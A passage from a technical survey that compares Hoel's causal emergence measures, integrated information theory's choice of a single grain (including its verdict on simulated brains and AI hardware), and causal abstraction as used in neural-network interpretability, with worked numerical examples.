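CP can't rise above 1, so the degree of causal emergence is 0.33. Hoel continues the path until only state 0 remains separate, but the further mergers don't raise CP. He needs a rule for ties because a five-state description and a two-state description can both have a CP of 1, even though the two-state description is much less detailed.

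In this account, the microscale contributes two thirds of the final score before any grouping, and the macroscale adds the remaining third without reducing the microscale's contribution.

Hoel also measures how evenly the gains are spread along a path, which he calls emergent complexity. He divides each gain by the total to get a share pᵢ, and calculates the entropy of the shares:

Emergent complexity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

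The result is 0 if one step provides the whole gain. If all L steps contribute equally, it reaches its maximum of log₂ L.

Hoel compares two further systems, each with eight states that end up in two groups of four. In one system, the members of each group behave identically. CP rises from 0.14 to 0.41, and the last merger adds 0.18. Hoel calls such a system "top-heavy", and its emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the other system, one member of each group behaves differently from the rest, which creates a natural intermediate level. Its emergent complexity is 2.56 bits, close to the maximum of 2.58 for six steps. The preprint gave 2.07 bits for this system, but the two systems rank in the same order.

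Emergent complexity does not measure the amount of emergence, since the second system has the higher complexity but a total gain of only 0.13, about half that of the first. The first system also scores well above 0, even though it was designed to have no intermediate structure, because merging identical states one at a time produces a small gain at each step. A complexity score is therefore more useful for comparing systems of similar size than for deciding whether a single system has intermediate levels.

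### All the groupings at once

A single path leaves out most of the ways to describe a system. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the method to the full lattice of groupings, from the microscale at the bottom to a single group containing every state at the top. A system with eight states has 4,140 such groupings.

One of their examples has six states and a microscale CP of 0.63. Grouping the states into three pairs raises CP to 0.84 when each pair mostly leads back to itself. A different grouping into three lowers CP to 0.13 because it mixes states with different effects. Coarse-graining therefore doesn't automatically raise CP, even though it always reduces the number of states.

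Jansma and Hoel calculate what a grouping adds by taking its CP and subtracting the highest CP of any finer grouping on a path leading up to it. If the result is positive, the grouping belongs to what they call the system's emergent hierarchy. Their example has five states: one that the system leaves but never enters, two that form a cycle, and two that it never leaves. Five of the 52 possible groupings make a positive contribution, and the grouping that sorts the states into these three types contributes the most.

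In the noisy four-state system, the microscale contributes 0.41. Merging any two of states 1, 2 and 3 raises CP to 0.58, so each of those three groupings contributes 0.17. Merging all three raises CP to 1, so that grouping contributes 0.42, the gain over the best finer grouping. The other ten groupings contribute nothing.

These contributions add up to about 1.35, although CP can't exceed 1. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the contributions generally don't sum to the maximum, so they are not shares of a fixed amount of causation. The example also has three states, 1, 2 and 3, that behave identically, so merging 1 with 2 and leaving out 3 is arbitrary. The method still counts that grouping as a level that contributes to how the system works, which raises doubt about what it means for a level to belong to the hierarchy.

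Jansma and Hoel's measure of complexity addresses part of this problem. Complexity is higher when the gains are spread more evenly from bottom to top, as before, and also when they differ more between groupings with the same number of groups. Three interchangeable pairs, as in the four-state system, lower a system's complexity.

They then show that a designer can choose where emergence occurs. In one design, each state in a ring leads back to itself with probability 0.2 and to the next state with probability 0.8. Merging only part of the ring adds nothing, but merging all of it produces a macrostate that always leads back to itself. They use such rings to build seven-state systems in which only one macroscale, out of 877 possible groupings, adds anything.

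They also simulated networks of 40 states in which new states tend to connect to ones that already have many connections. When this tendency was weak, most of the gains came from small groupings near the microscale, and when it was strong, they came from large ones. Complexity peaked in between, near the strength that produces scale-free networks. These results come from sampled paths because 40 states have too many possible groupings to search them all.

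The evidence for the theory so far comes from small systems whose transition matrices the researchers already knew in full. Hoel and Jansma nevertheless suggest that human freedom requires the psychological level to contribute significantly to what the brain and body do, and that designers of brain implants should take care to preserve that contribution. Hoel also proposes analysing artificial neural networks and their concepts at several scales.

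### How much the revision answers

The revised theory largely avoids the objection that only one level is counted as causal, because several levels can contribute, normally including the microscale. Hoel no longer needs Kim's exclusion principle, which the first version used to infer from a level's higher EI that only that level contained causes.

Aaronson's objection is harder to answer. Hoel still recommends a uniform distribution at each scale but says that causal emergence no longer requires one. Jansma and Hoel go further and say that the revision disposes of earlier mathematical criticisms, including one by Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee. The main evidence is a system with eight states in two groups of four, where each state is equally likely to lead to any member of its own group. If all eight states are equally likely now, they will be equally likely at the next step too. Hoel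 uses a stationary distribution of this kind at both levels. It makes the two groups equally likely as well, so the macroscale's distribution is the microscale's after grouping, which meets Aaronson's condition. EI is 1 bit at both levels, so there is no causal emergence under the first version, but CP rises from one third at the microscale to 1 at the macroscale.

CP is determinism minus degeneracy, which under any intervention distribution equals the mutual information between cause and effect divided by log₂ n. When both levels share a distribution, grouping can't increase the mutual information, so any rise in CP must come from dividing by a smaller number. In the example, the mutual information is 1 bit throughout, and the divisor falls from 3 to 1.

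There is a good reason to divide by log₂ n. The microscale in this example distinguishes eight states, which takes 3 bits, but only 1 of those bits affects what happens next. CP reflects the fact that two thirds of the detail is causally idle and that the macroscale leaves it out. This fact about the system is objective and doesn't depend on favouring one group over another. But the macroscale only removes useless distinctions and doesn't add information. Aaronson's central point, that complete knowledge of the microstate predicts at least as well as knowledge of the macrostate, still stands.

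Using sufficiency and necessity directly, without entropies, makes the contrast between scales larger. In the same example, the score rises from 0.14 at the microscale to 1 at the macroscale. Much of the rise comes from a change in what counts as the effect, since a microscale cause must bring about one exact state, while a macroscale cause only has to bring about any one of four.

The size of the gain still depends on the choice of interventions. In the noisy four-state system, CP rises by 0.59 when interventions are distributed uniformly at each scale, but by 0.41 when the macroscale inherits its distribution from the microscale. Jansma and Hoel defend the uniform distribution as the equivalent of a randomised trial at each scale. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) also uses a uniform distribution, applying it separately to each macroscale variable.

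Comolatti and Hoel point out that giving all possibilities equal weight can lead to absurd results. If a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, the Queen of England also failed to water it, and a uniform distribution gives her failure as much weight as the friend's. They prefer to consider only alternatives close to what actually happened, although they accept a uniform distribution when the model already contains only sensible possibilities. Claims that one system has more causal emergence than another therefore need to specify the distribution, even if the choice matters less for whether a gain exists.

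The revision doesn't change much in the dispute with Dewhurst. *Quantifying emergent complexity* claims that macroscales may be reducible to their microscales, but that their gains in CP "are by definition not". The gain is irreducible in the sense that the microscale has a lower score. Yet anyone with the microscale's transition matrix can calculate every macroscale's score from it, as Hoel does. Dewhurst could therefore treat CP, like EI, as a way to find the most useful causal description. Hoel's answer to those who think such descriptions are only compressions is that a grouping can be consistent with the microscale and still add nothing to CP.

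No grouping raises CP when the microscale is a permutation, meaning that each state leads with certainty to one state and no two states lead to the same one. Hoel demonstrates this with the system of two groups of four. Over 50 steps, he makes each state less likely to lead to other members of its group and more likely to lead to itself. The gain in CP shrinks throughout and reaches 0 when every state leads only to itself. The two groups remain a perfectly accurate description, but the microscale no longer has any noise or overlap for them to remove.

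The revised theory therefore depends on the nature of fundamental physics, just as the first version did. Hoel adds to his earlier point about outside noise, noting that chaotic systems can amplify even tiny uncertainties. He also argues that a model of the whole universe cannot include causation in the relevant sense, because nobody is outside the universe to intervene.

This protects the theory's use in ordinary science, but it makes causal emergence depend on where a model's boundary is drawn. Part of the noise in a model of a brain region comes from the rest of the brain and body, which the model leaves out. If including them turned the transition matrix into a permutation, the region's macroscale would no longer have a higher CP than its microscale, even though the region itself had not changed.

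## How integrated information theory picks one grain

In causal emergence, the modeller chooses the system's boundary. Integrated information theory can't allow this because, according to the theory, a conscious system exists for itself, regardless of what anyone includes in a model. The theory therefore uses a single rule to fix both the system's boundary and its grain.

The theory starts from experience. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) name five properties that they take to be true of every experience, and turn each into a requirement on the physical system behind it. Three of these requirements affect the choice of grain. The system must have cause-effect power over itself, meaning that its present state depends on its own past and affects its own future. It must be irreducible, so that treating it as separate parts would lose something.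 It must also be definite, consisting of one particular set of units and no others.

### How φ measures irreducibility

Integrated information, or φ (phi), measures irreducibility. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two on/off units, A and B, both currently off. Each unit is on at the next step with probability 0.95 if both units are on now, 0.06 if only the other unit is on, and 0.05 otherwise.

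1. Find the probability of the next state that the present state favours. Here both units stay off, with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025.
2. Cut the connections between A and B, and feed each unit random input in place of its neighbour's signal. Each then stays off with probability 0.945, the average of 0.95 and 0.94, and both do so with probability 0.893.
3. Compare the two: 0.9025 × log₂(0.9025 / 0.893) = 0.014.
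4. Make the same comparison for the past, asking how strongly the present state points back to one previous state. This gives 0.005.
5. Take the smaller number, so φ = 0.005.

A larger system can be cut in many ways, and φ is calculated from the cut that makes the least difference, after adjusting for the number of connections it severs. If one part of a system never receives anything from the rest, some cut makes no difference, so φ is 0.

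Like effective information, φ gives every state of the units equal weight. Albantakis and colleagues argue that what a system is for itself can't depend on how often an observer has seen each state. But IIT applies equal weighting separately at each grain, so Aaronson's objection to comparing levels through different experiments also applies to φ.

### The exclusion postulate

Many overlapping sets of units can have a φ above 0. According to the exclusion postulate, only the set with the highest φ exists for itself, and no other set that shares any of its parts does. Proponents call this set a complex. The comparison also covers different grains, so a complex must have a higher φ than every system that groups the same parts into larger units or longer time steps.

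Suppose we group A and B into one macro unit, α, which is on only when both are on. If α is off, it stays off with probability 0.997, and if it is on, it stays on with probability 0.9025. A single unit has no parts to separate, so we compare its behaviour with what would follow from a random state of α. This gives a φ of 0.788, far above the pair's 0.005, so the complex is α, and A and B don't exist as two units from its point of view.

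Part of this gain comes from a change in the comparison, because we compare the pair with itself cut in two but compare α with chance. If we compared the pair with chance too, it would score 0.14. The rest of the gain, from 0.14 to 0.788, comes from causes and effects that are more selective at the coarser grain.

### From averages to black boxes

IIT researchers first searched for the grain with the most integrated information in *Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel et al., 2016). They grouped nearly identical logic gates and averaged their states. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2016) explains that the groups could have more integrated information than the gates, mainly because grouping reduced noise and overlap.

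Averages work for a gas but not for a neuron, whose synapses, cell body and axon have different functions. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi therefore introduced black boxes. The state of a black box is the state of its output part at a set moment, so a neuron is "on" when its axon fires, whatever its synapses are doing. Black-boxing helps mainly by increasing integration, because boxes can share more inputs and outputs than their parts do.

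These early methods tested a macro system by cutting between its micro parts, sometimes through a macro unit. That is inconsistent, because a system that exists for itself as a few macro units can't be divided inside those units. In *Intrinsic units*, which first appeared in 2024, Marshall and colleagues cut only between macro units, but they require each macro unit to be "maximally irreducible within", meaning that it has a higher φ than any smaller system one could build from its parts. It doesn't need a higher φ than larger systems, because under that requirement no unit could belong to a complex.

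An example with four units in a square shows why the condition is needed. Each unit strongly influences its horizontal neighbour but has no connection to its vertical one. An experimenter wants to group the vertical neighbours into pairs. Each unit has a φ of 0.024 by itself, but each vertical pair has a φ of 0, so the pairs don't qualify as units. Adding a very weak vertical connection raises each pair's φ to 0.005, which is still below that of a single unit. The pairs qualify only when the vertical connection is strong.

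Macro units, like micro units, must also have exactly two states. Marshall and colleagues argue that allowing more than two would let differences at the micro grain count towards the macro grain's causal power.

### Two ways to group one circuit

Another circuit in *Intrinsic units* has two pairs of units, A and B, and C and D, all off. A unit is unlikely to come on unless both units in the other pair are on. Its chance of coming on is 0.05, plus 0.8 if they are, 0.1 if its own partner is on and 0.01 if it is on itself. At the micro grain, either pair alone has the highest φ, 0.044, while the whole circuit has only 0.020.

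Marshall and colleagues coarse-grain each pair by treating it as on when both members are on. This gives two macro units that roughly copy each other, with a φ of 1.004. If we instead treat each pair as a black box, with A and C as the outputs, and ignore B and D, the same formula gives about 0.30. The black boxes still have a higher φ than the micro grain, but a lower one than the coarse-grained pairs, because the circuit responds to whether both members of a pair are on and each box leaves one of them out.

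Black-boxing does better when the parts are specialised. In an eight-unit circuit with two mirror-image halves, one unit in each half carries the signal across to the other. Reading the state of each half from that unit over two time steps raises φ to 1.118, from a maximum of 0.135 at the micro grain.

### When a system is too predictable

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi changed the formula in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025). They considered a unit that always keeps its present state. An experimenter can switch it on and off and see that its state makes a difference. But if the unit is on and nobody interferes, it can only stay on, so they argue that it makes no difference to itself.

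They therefore require two things. The present state must make one next state more likely than chance, which they call specification and which φ already measured. It must also leave other next states possible, which they call differentiation. For a unit that keeps its state with probability p, where p is at least 0.5:

- Specification = p × log₂(2p)
- Differentiation = −log₂ p

The unit's φ is the smaller of its specification and its differentiation. A perfectly reliable unit has a specification of 1 and a differentiation of 0, and a purely random one has the reverse, so both have a φ of 0. The highest possible φ is 0.427, when p is 0.744.

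This change separates IIT from causal emergence more sharply. A system in which each state leads with certainty to a different state has the maximum causal primitives score of 1, but its φ is now 0.

A macro unit can still have a higher φ than its micro units under the new formula, depending on how deterministic the system is. In the two-unit example, α is so likely to stay off that its differentiation is only 0.004. Its φ falls from 0.788 to 0.004, just below the pair's 0.005, so the micro grain is selected. Mayner and colleagues varied the noise and found that α has the higher φ only when the chance of coming on, 0.05 in the example, rises above 0.096.

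Applying both formulas to the four-unit circuit changes the order of the three descriptions:

| Description of the circuit | φ, original formula | φ, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|
| One pair at the micro grain | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Two coarse-grained pairs | 1.004 | 0.02 |
| Two black-boxed pairs | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The coarse-grained pairs both stay off with probability 0.986, which leaves almost no alternative, while the corresponding probability for the black boxes is 0.81. IIT still picks a macro grain, but a different one. Revising a measure usually changes only how well a description scores, but in IIT it changes which units exist.

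### Why IIT examines the chip and not the program

If a computer simulates a conscious brain neuron by neuron, the simulated neurons are not the right grain under IIT. This is because cause-effect power belongs to physical parts that one can manipulate, and a simulated neuron is a pattern of values in the computer's memory. *Consciousness* (2014) compares a simulated neuron to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer.

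*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) tests the idea on a system small enough to analyse, and *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes the result. A basic computer of 117 units, with a clock, data registers and a stored program, simulates a target system of four units. The computer takes eight updates to compute each of the target's steps, but the two go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

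The four target units form one complex. The computer as a whole has a φ of 0 and breaks into 24 small complexes, each with a very simple causal structure. When the researchers replaced the target with one that follows a different rule, the new target's causal structure was very different, but the computer's remained much the same. The computer didn't match the target at coarser grains either, because the parts of the computer that qualify as units don't correspond to the parts of the simulation, and signals pass through bottlenecks that keep the whole from being integrated.

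*Only what exists can cause* (2022) goes further and concludes that since the computer doesn't exist as a single entity, "it cannot cause". Interventionism doesn't support this claim, because overwriting a value in a register changes what the computer does next, which makes the value a cause by interventionist standards.

A neural network on a digital chip is in the same position as the simulated target. Its activations are numbers that the chip writes to memory and later overwrites. IIT would analyse the transistors, which *Consciousness* suggests would form many small complexes that each last about one clock tick. The result would be the same for a language model and a spreadsheet. Layers and features could still describe the network accurately, but they would not be units of anything that exists for itself.

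The theory doesn't rule out conscious machines. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure much like a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense. Marshall and colleagues plan to analyse neuromorphic chips, whose physical parts work in parallel somewhat like neurons. Such a chip would still need the right wiring. A network whose signals only run forwards has a φ of 0, even if each unit is a separate physical part, because the later layers don't affect the first.

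Nobody has calculated φ for a real AI chip, and the 117-unit computer is a poor model of a chip that performs thousands of operations at once. Marshall and colleagues limit their conclusion to conventional computers with a stored program. Under the 2025 formula, φ is 0 for both the computer and the target if every unit is perfectly deterministic, so their φ values can differ only if there is some randomness. Marshall and colleagues propose adding randomness to both systems in their next study.

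### Does only one grain exist?

Proponents of IIT infer exclusion from the definiteness of experience. A person looking at a room has one experience of the whole scene, without a second, separate experience of its left half. To explain why one set of units is selected over the others, proponents add a principle of maximal existence, which holds that among competing candidates, the one that exists is the one that exists the most, as measured by φ. They also argue that if complexes overlapped, the same causal power would be counted twice.

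Experience seems to support a weaker claim than this. My experience has definite limits, but that doesn't rule out my neurons supporting another experience at a different grain, because I wouldn't notice it. The argument about double counting resembles Kim's exclusion principle and has the same weakness. If causal power depends on which differences matter, two grains can both have it, because it isn't a fixed quantity divided between them.

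The postulate explains some things that would be awkward for a theory with many conscious grains. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues use it to explain why a person is conscious but a nation is not, and why viewers see motion in a film but aren't aware of single neurons firing. The postulate also predicts that if the brain's units are minicolumns (small columns of neurons) that update about every 30 milliseconds, a faster change will not alter experience unless it switches a minicolumn's state.

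Another problem is that small changes can switch the winner. Mayner and colleagues studied a six-unit system in which a setting, K, controls how deterministic the behaviour is. All six units form one complex when K is above roughly 0.775, and below that the system splits into complexes of two. In the two-unit example, raising the noise from just below 0.096 to just above it replaces a complex of two units with a complex of one, though the behaviour barely changes. The definition requires the winner to have a strictly higher φ, so in an exact tie neither system would qualify.

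IIT's answer is that the maximum of φ always provides a reason for the border. Its proponents can also point out that consciousness sometimes disappears quickly. In deep sleep, slow waves interrupt the causal interactions between brain areas, and according to Marshall and colleagues this loss of integration explains why experience fades. That makes a sudden break-up of a complex plausible. This evidence is less helpful when two grains of the same tissue have almost equal φ, because the theory then implies a change in what exists without any measurable change.

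Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, uses a thought experiment to question what IIT implies about digital hardware. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial ones that respond in the same way, so the person's behaviour and reports never change. If the replacements are ordinary digital processors, IIT implies that consciousness is lost at some point. This is because IIT requires units to be irreducible, so a processor with a φ of 0 as a whole can't serve as one unit of a larger complex, however well it imitates a neuron. The person would still sincerely report experiences, which makes it hard to see how their reports could ever have been evidence of what they experienced.

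### The size of the search

In principle, finding a complex means comparing every set of units at every grain. The number of candidates grows extremely fast. A pair of on/off units over one time step can form a macro unit in 14 ways, one for each rule that turns the pair's states into "on" and "off". For four units over two time steps, as in each half of the eight-unit circuit, the number is about 10⁷⁷. Marshall and colleagues didn't check them all, so their figures of 1.004 and 1.118 show that some macro grain beats the micro grain, but not which grain is best.

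For a brain, researchers also lack the complete transition matrix. *Intrinsic units* accepts that nobody will identify real complexes from full microphysical knowledge and that the theory can at most guide the search for candidates. In 2025, Marshall and colleagues proposed testing only the most promising states and cuts, and using random samples to estimate φ with a margin of error. They warn that existing approximations of φ can't yet reliably test the theory because they haven't been checked systematically against exact values.

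This matters for the dispute about computers. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that the dispute should be settled by seeing which theory best explains human consciousness, not by building more sophisticated machines. IIT has some support from human studies. It inspired a clinical index of how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is, and the index reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious patients. This is evidence that consciousness needs both integration and variety, but it doesn't test whether only one grain exists, since a theory without the exclusion postulate could predict the same result.

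### Choosing a grain without exclusion

Functionalists, who hold that a mind depends on how its states affect one another and not on what it is made of, face the same question. *Does neural computation feel like something?* points out that the brain computes at many levels and that it is unclear why only some of them are conscious. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) call this the grain-selection problem.

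Kanai and Ma begin by excluding arbitrary groupings. Physical processes inside the system must carry it from one group of states to another, interventions must have regular effects on the groups, and the present group together with the input must determine the next group. A rock whose states somebody has labelled as thoughts fails these tests. However, several grains of one system can pass, and Kanai and Ma admit that they have no rule for choosing between them. They mention integrated information and effective information as possible criteria. Their main result is that if two systems have the same causal organisation at the relevant grain, they share whatever conscious properties depend on that organisation.

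Kanai and Ma disagree with IIT on two points. They think that taking a computer's hardware elements as its units is already an outside observer's choice, since a unit could instead be a weighted mixture of many hardware variables. They also allow that a system could be conscious at more than one grain, which IIT's exclusion postulate rules out, so a simulation might be conscious at its own coarse grain whatever happens in the transistors. They claim only that the conclusion about simulations depends on exclusion, not that the postulate is false.

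That second point is not quite enough to reverse the verdict on the 117-unit computer. Exclusion removes grains that have some integrated information but less than the maximum, whereas the computer doesn't reproduce the target's causal structure at any grain. A functionalist also has to reject IIT's conditions on units. One condition is that two units in the same complex can't share micro parts, and weighted mixtures usually do. This condition would also exclude most features of a neural network, even on suitable hardware, if each feature is a direction that draws on many of the same units as the others.

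## Causal abstraction and when a high-level model is true of a system

Kanai and Ma exclude arbitrary groupings partly by requiring that interventions have regular effects on the groups. Causal abstraction makes a requirement of this kind exact. Given two structural causal models, one detailed and one coarse, it tests whether the coarse model correctly predicts the effects of interventions in the detailed one.

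### From climate maps to neural networks

Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona developed an early version of causal abstraction in the mid-2010s, while looking for ways to learn high-level causes from detailed measurements. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) describe one of these studies in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. The low-level model contained wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points in the equatorial Pacific. The researchers wanted one coarse variable for wind and one for temperature, such that setting the wind variable to a given value would have the same effect on the temperature variable, whichever arrangement of individual winds produced that value. One state of the resulting temperature variable corresponded to El Niño, the periodic warming of that part of the ocean.

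Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) then proposed a general definition, exact transformation, in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Beckers and Halpern (2018) argued in *Abstracting Causal Models* that this definition was too permissive, and proposed a series of stricter ones. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) extended the theory in *Causal Abstraction* to the kinds of intervention researchers perform on neural networks. A survey, *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), credits Geiger's group with the first use of causal abstraction in interpretability.

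### Two routes to the same result

Comparing a low-level model with a high-level one requires two functions. The abstraction map τ (tau) turns each low-level state into a high-level state, and ω (omega) turns low-level interventions into high-level ones. For the air in a room, τ turns an arrangement of molecules into a temperature, and ω turns "put the molecules in this arrangement" into do(temperature = 17°C).

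Call the low-level model L and the high-level model H, and let Run(L, i) be the state that L reaches after intervention i. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every allowed intervention i:

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

This is the consistency equation. It can be drawn as a square, with a low-level intervention in the bottom left corner and a high-level state in the top right. The route along the bottom and then up carries out the intervention in the low-level model, then translates the resulting state. The route up and then along the top translates the intervention, then carries it out in the high-level model. Mathematicians say the diagram commutes if both routes always arrive at the same state. If the models involve chance, both routes must give the same probabilities.

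Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate a failure with cholesterol. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but studies of diets that raised it gave contradictory results. The total is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, and Rubenstein and colleagues cite a medical consensus that LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. Two diets can raise the total equally, one through LDL and the other through HDL. Both translate into the same intervention on total cholesterol, so a high-level model has to predict the same effect for both, and it will be wrong about at least one. A sum or average works when its parts have the same effect. For a class of linear models, Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages satisfy the equation if every low-level cause has the same total influence on the low-level effects.

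The cholesterol case also shows how exact transformation handles ambiguous interventions. Hoel averages over the microstates in a group. The consistency equation instead requires every low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention to have the same high-level result, so there is no need to specify how likely each one is.

The definition puts two further conditions on ω. Every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention, so that it can be carried out. And ω must preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention only adds to another, the first can't undo the second once both are translated to the high level. Suppose the high-level variable is the sum of X₁ and X₂, and X₁ is always 1 unless someone changes it. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well makes it 0. At the low level, the second intervention leaves the first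 in place, but do(sum = 0) contradicts do(sum = 1), so this translation fails.

### Ruling out accidental matches

Beckers and Halpern show that two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. This happens, for instance, when the only allowed intervention is to do nothing and each model starts from one set of background conditions with certainty. Each model then has only one possible outcome, and a map that matches the two outcomes satisfies the equation. Their first repair, uniform transformation, requires the models to be consistent whatever the probabilities of the background conditions are.

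A pair of models can still pass even though X₁ causes X₂ in only one of them. Suppose X₂ copies X₁ in the first model, while in the second both variables get their values from outside and neither affects the other. The only interventions allowed are setting X₁ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. If ω matches do(X₁ = 1) with do(X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1), the outcomes always agree.

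The trick depends on choosing ω separately from τ. Here τ leaves every state unchanged, while ω turns an intervention on one variable into an intervention on two. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. A low-level intervention translates to a high-level one only if τ maps the states that remain possible under the first to exactly those that remain possible under the second. They also require every high-level state to correspond to at least one low-level state, which prevents the high-level model from containing detail missing from the low-level one. They call a model that meets these conditions a τ-abstraction. A later reformulation, *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), also avoids choosing a separate ω.

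With a τ-abstraction, the modeller can still leave out inconvenient interventions. Strong abstraction prevents this by requiring that every possible intervention on the high-level model have a low-level counterpart, and that the equation hold for every low-level intervention that has a translation.

Two of Beckers and Halpern's examples are τ-abstractions but fail this stricter test. The first describes an object by its velocity, height and mass at the low level, and by its kinetic and potential energy at the high level. Doubling the mass doubles both energies. But fixing only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so it translates into no high-level intervention, and the high-level model wrongly predicts no change. The high-level model passes only if the modeller excludes interventions on mass alone.

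The second example is a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels. The high-level model records how many pixels are black in the upper half and how many are black in the left half. These halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500. Setting one count can therefore restrict the values the other can take, so some high-level interventions have no low-level counterpart.

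Constructive abstraction also requires each high-level variable to have its own cluster of low-level variables, with no overlap between clusters, so high-level variables cannot share parts. The high-level model ignores any low-level variable outside the clusters. The no-overlap requirement may exclude little that strong abstraction allows, since both examples above involve shared parts. Mass contributes to both energies, and the upper left quarter of the grid contributes to both counts. Beckers and Halpern conjectured, but did not prove, that every strong abstraction is constructive, apart from minor technical exceptions.

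Most features of trained neural networks overlap. Geiger and colleagues deal with this by first re-expressing the activations in coordinates where the features no longer share variables.

### A network that compares two pairs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to say whether two pairs match, meaning that the members are the same in both pairs or different in both. So (0, 0) matches (1, 1), and (0, 1) matches (1, 0), but (0, 0) does not match (0, 1). Psychologists use versions of this task with pictures to study abstract reasoning, and chimpanzees have succeeded at it while pigeons have not.

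The high-level model is a circuit with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, that solves the task in two stages:

- B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
- B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0
- C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

The low-level model is a neural network with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output, Y. Every unit uses a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. The first hidden layer calculates differences within each pair:

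- H₁ = ReLU(X₁ − X₂)
- H₂ = ReLU(X₂ − X₁)
- H₃ = ReLU(X₃ − X₄)
- H₄ = ReLU(X₄ − X₃)

Let a stand for H₁ + H₂, which is 0 if the first pair is the same and 1 if it is different, and let b stand for H₃ + H₄, which does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer calculates ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output layer multiplies these by the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 and adds them up:

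Y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

The pairs count as alike if Y is 0 and as not alike if Y is above 0. The last two weights have to be negative. If they were +0.99, two pairs that each contain different items would give a Y of 1.98, and the network would wrongly classify the pairs as not alike. With weights of −0.99, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0.

The abstraction map matches each input of the network with an input of the circuit. It sets B₁ to 1 if H₁ = H₂, B₂ to 1 if H₃ = H₄, and C to 1 if Y is 0. It ignores the second hidden layer.

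Suppose the first pair is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 0). Then H₁ is 1, the other three units are 0, and Y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the network's answer is "not alike". If we set H₁ and H₂ to 0 from outside without changing the inputs, Y falls to 0 and the answer changes to "alike". The network now behaves as if the two values in the first pair were equal. The circuit predicts this change, because do(B₁ = 1) makes B₁ equal to B₂.

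The match holds for every setting of H₁ and H₂ that some input produces:

| H₁ and H₂ set to | Second pair | Y | Network's answer | Circuit's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Same | 0 | Alike | Alike |
| 0 and 0 | Different | 0.01 | Not alike | Not alike |
| 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | Same | 0.01 | Not alike | Not alike |
| 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | Different | 0 | Alike | Alike |

The network treats its two pairs symmetrically, so the same results hold for H₃ and H₄. These interventions show that H₁ and H₂ together carry the information "first pair same" and that the rest of the network uses it. Neither unit carries it alone. For example, H₁ is 0 both when the first pair is the same and when it is (0, 1).

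Geiger and colleagues prove that any map of this kind combines three operations, and this network needs all of them. Marginalisation drops variables, here the second hidden layer. Variable merge treats several variables as one, here H₁ and H₂. Value merge treats several values as one, here (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both become "different". They compare value merge to Yablo's pigeon, for which crimson and scarlet both count as red.

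However, the map needs a restriction. No input makes H₁ and H₂ both positive, but an experimenter can set both to 1. The two units are then equal, so the map classifies the first pair as the same. If the second pair is also the same, the circuit predicts "alike", but Y is 0.02 and the network's answer is "not alike".

Classifying (1, 1) as "different" would repair that case, but other settings have no correct label. Suppose we set H₁ to 0.001 and H₂ to 0. If the second pair is the same, Y is slightly above 0, as if the first pair were different. If the second pair is different, Y is about 0.008, as if the first pair were the same. Beckers and Halpern require the map to cover every low-level state, a requirement this network can't meet if its units may take any value. Geiger and colleagues allow the map to be undefined for activations that no input produces. They can then use interchange interventions,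 which copy activations from one input to another, but they can't change activations arbitrarily. The circuit is true of the network only within its normal range of activity.

### When the match is only approximate

Few scientific models satisfy the consistency equation exactly. Chalupka and his colleagues' climate model didn't, and the ideal gas law is slightly inaccurate for every real gas.

Geiger and colleagues give a numerical example. The low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the high-level model adds multiples of ten. The map rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. At the low level, 17 + 25 = 42, which rounds down to 40. Rounding first gives 10 + 20 = 30. The two results differ by 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs, and agree otherwise. No high-level equation could remove the error, because 12 and 25 also round down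 to 10 and 20, but their sum, 37, rounds down to 30.

The average error is 4.5 and the largest is 10, so how good the high-level model looks depends on which number we report. Beckers and colleagues begin with the largest error. They choose a measure of distance between high-level states, compare the two routes for every allowed intervention under every set of background conditions, and take the greatest distance. If this is no more than α, the high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction. An α of 0 means the match is exact.

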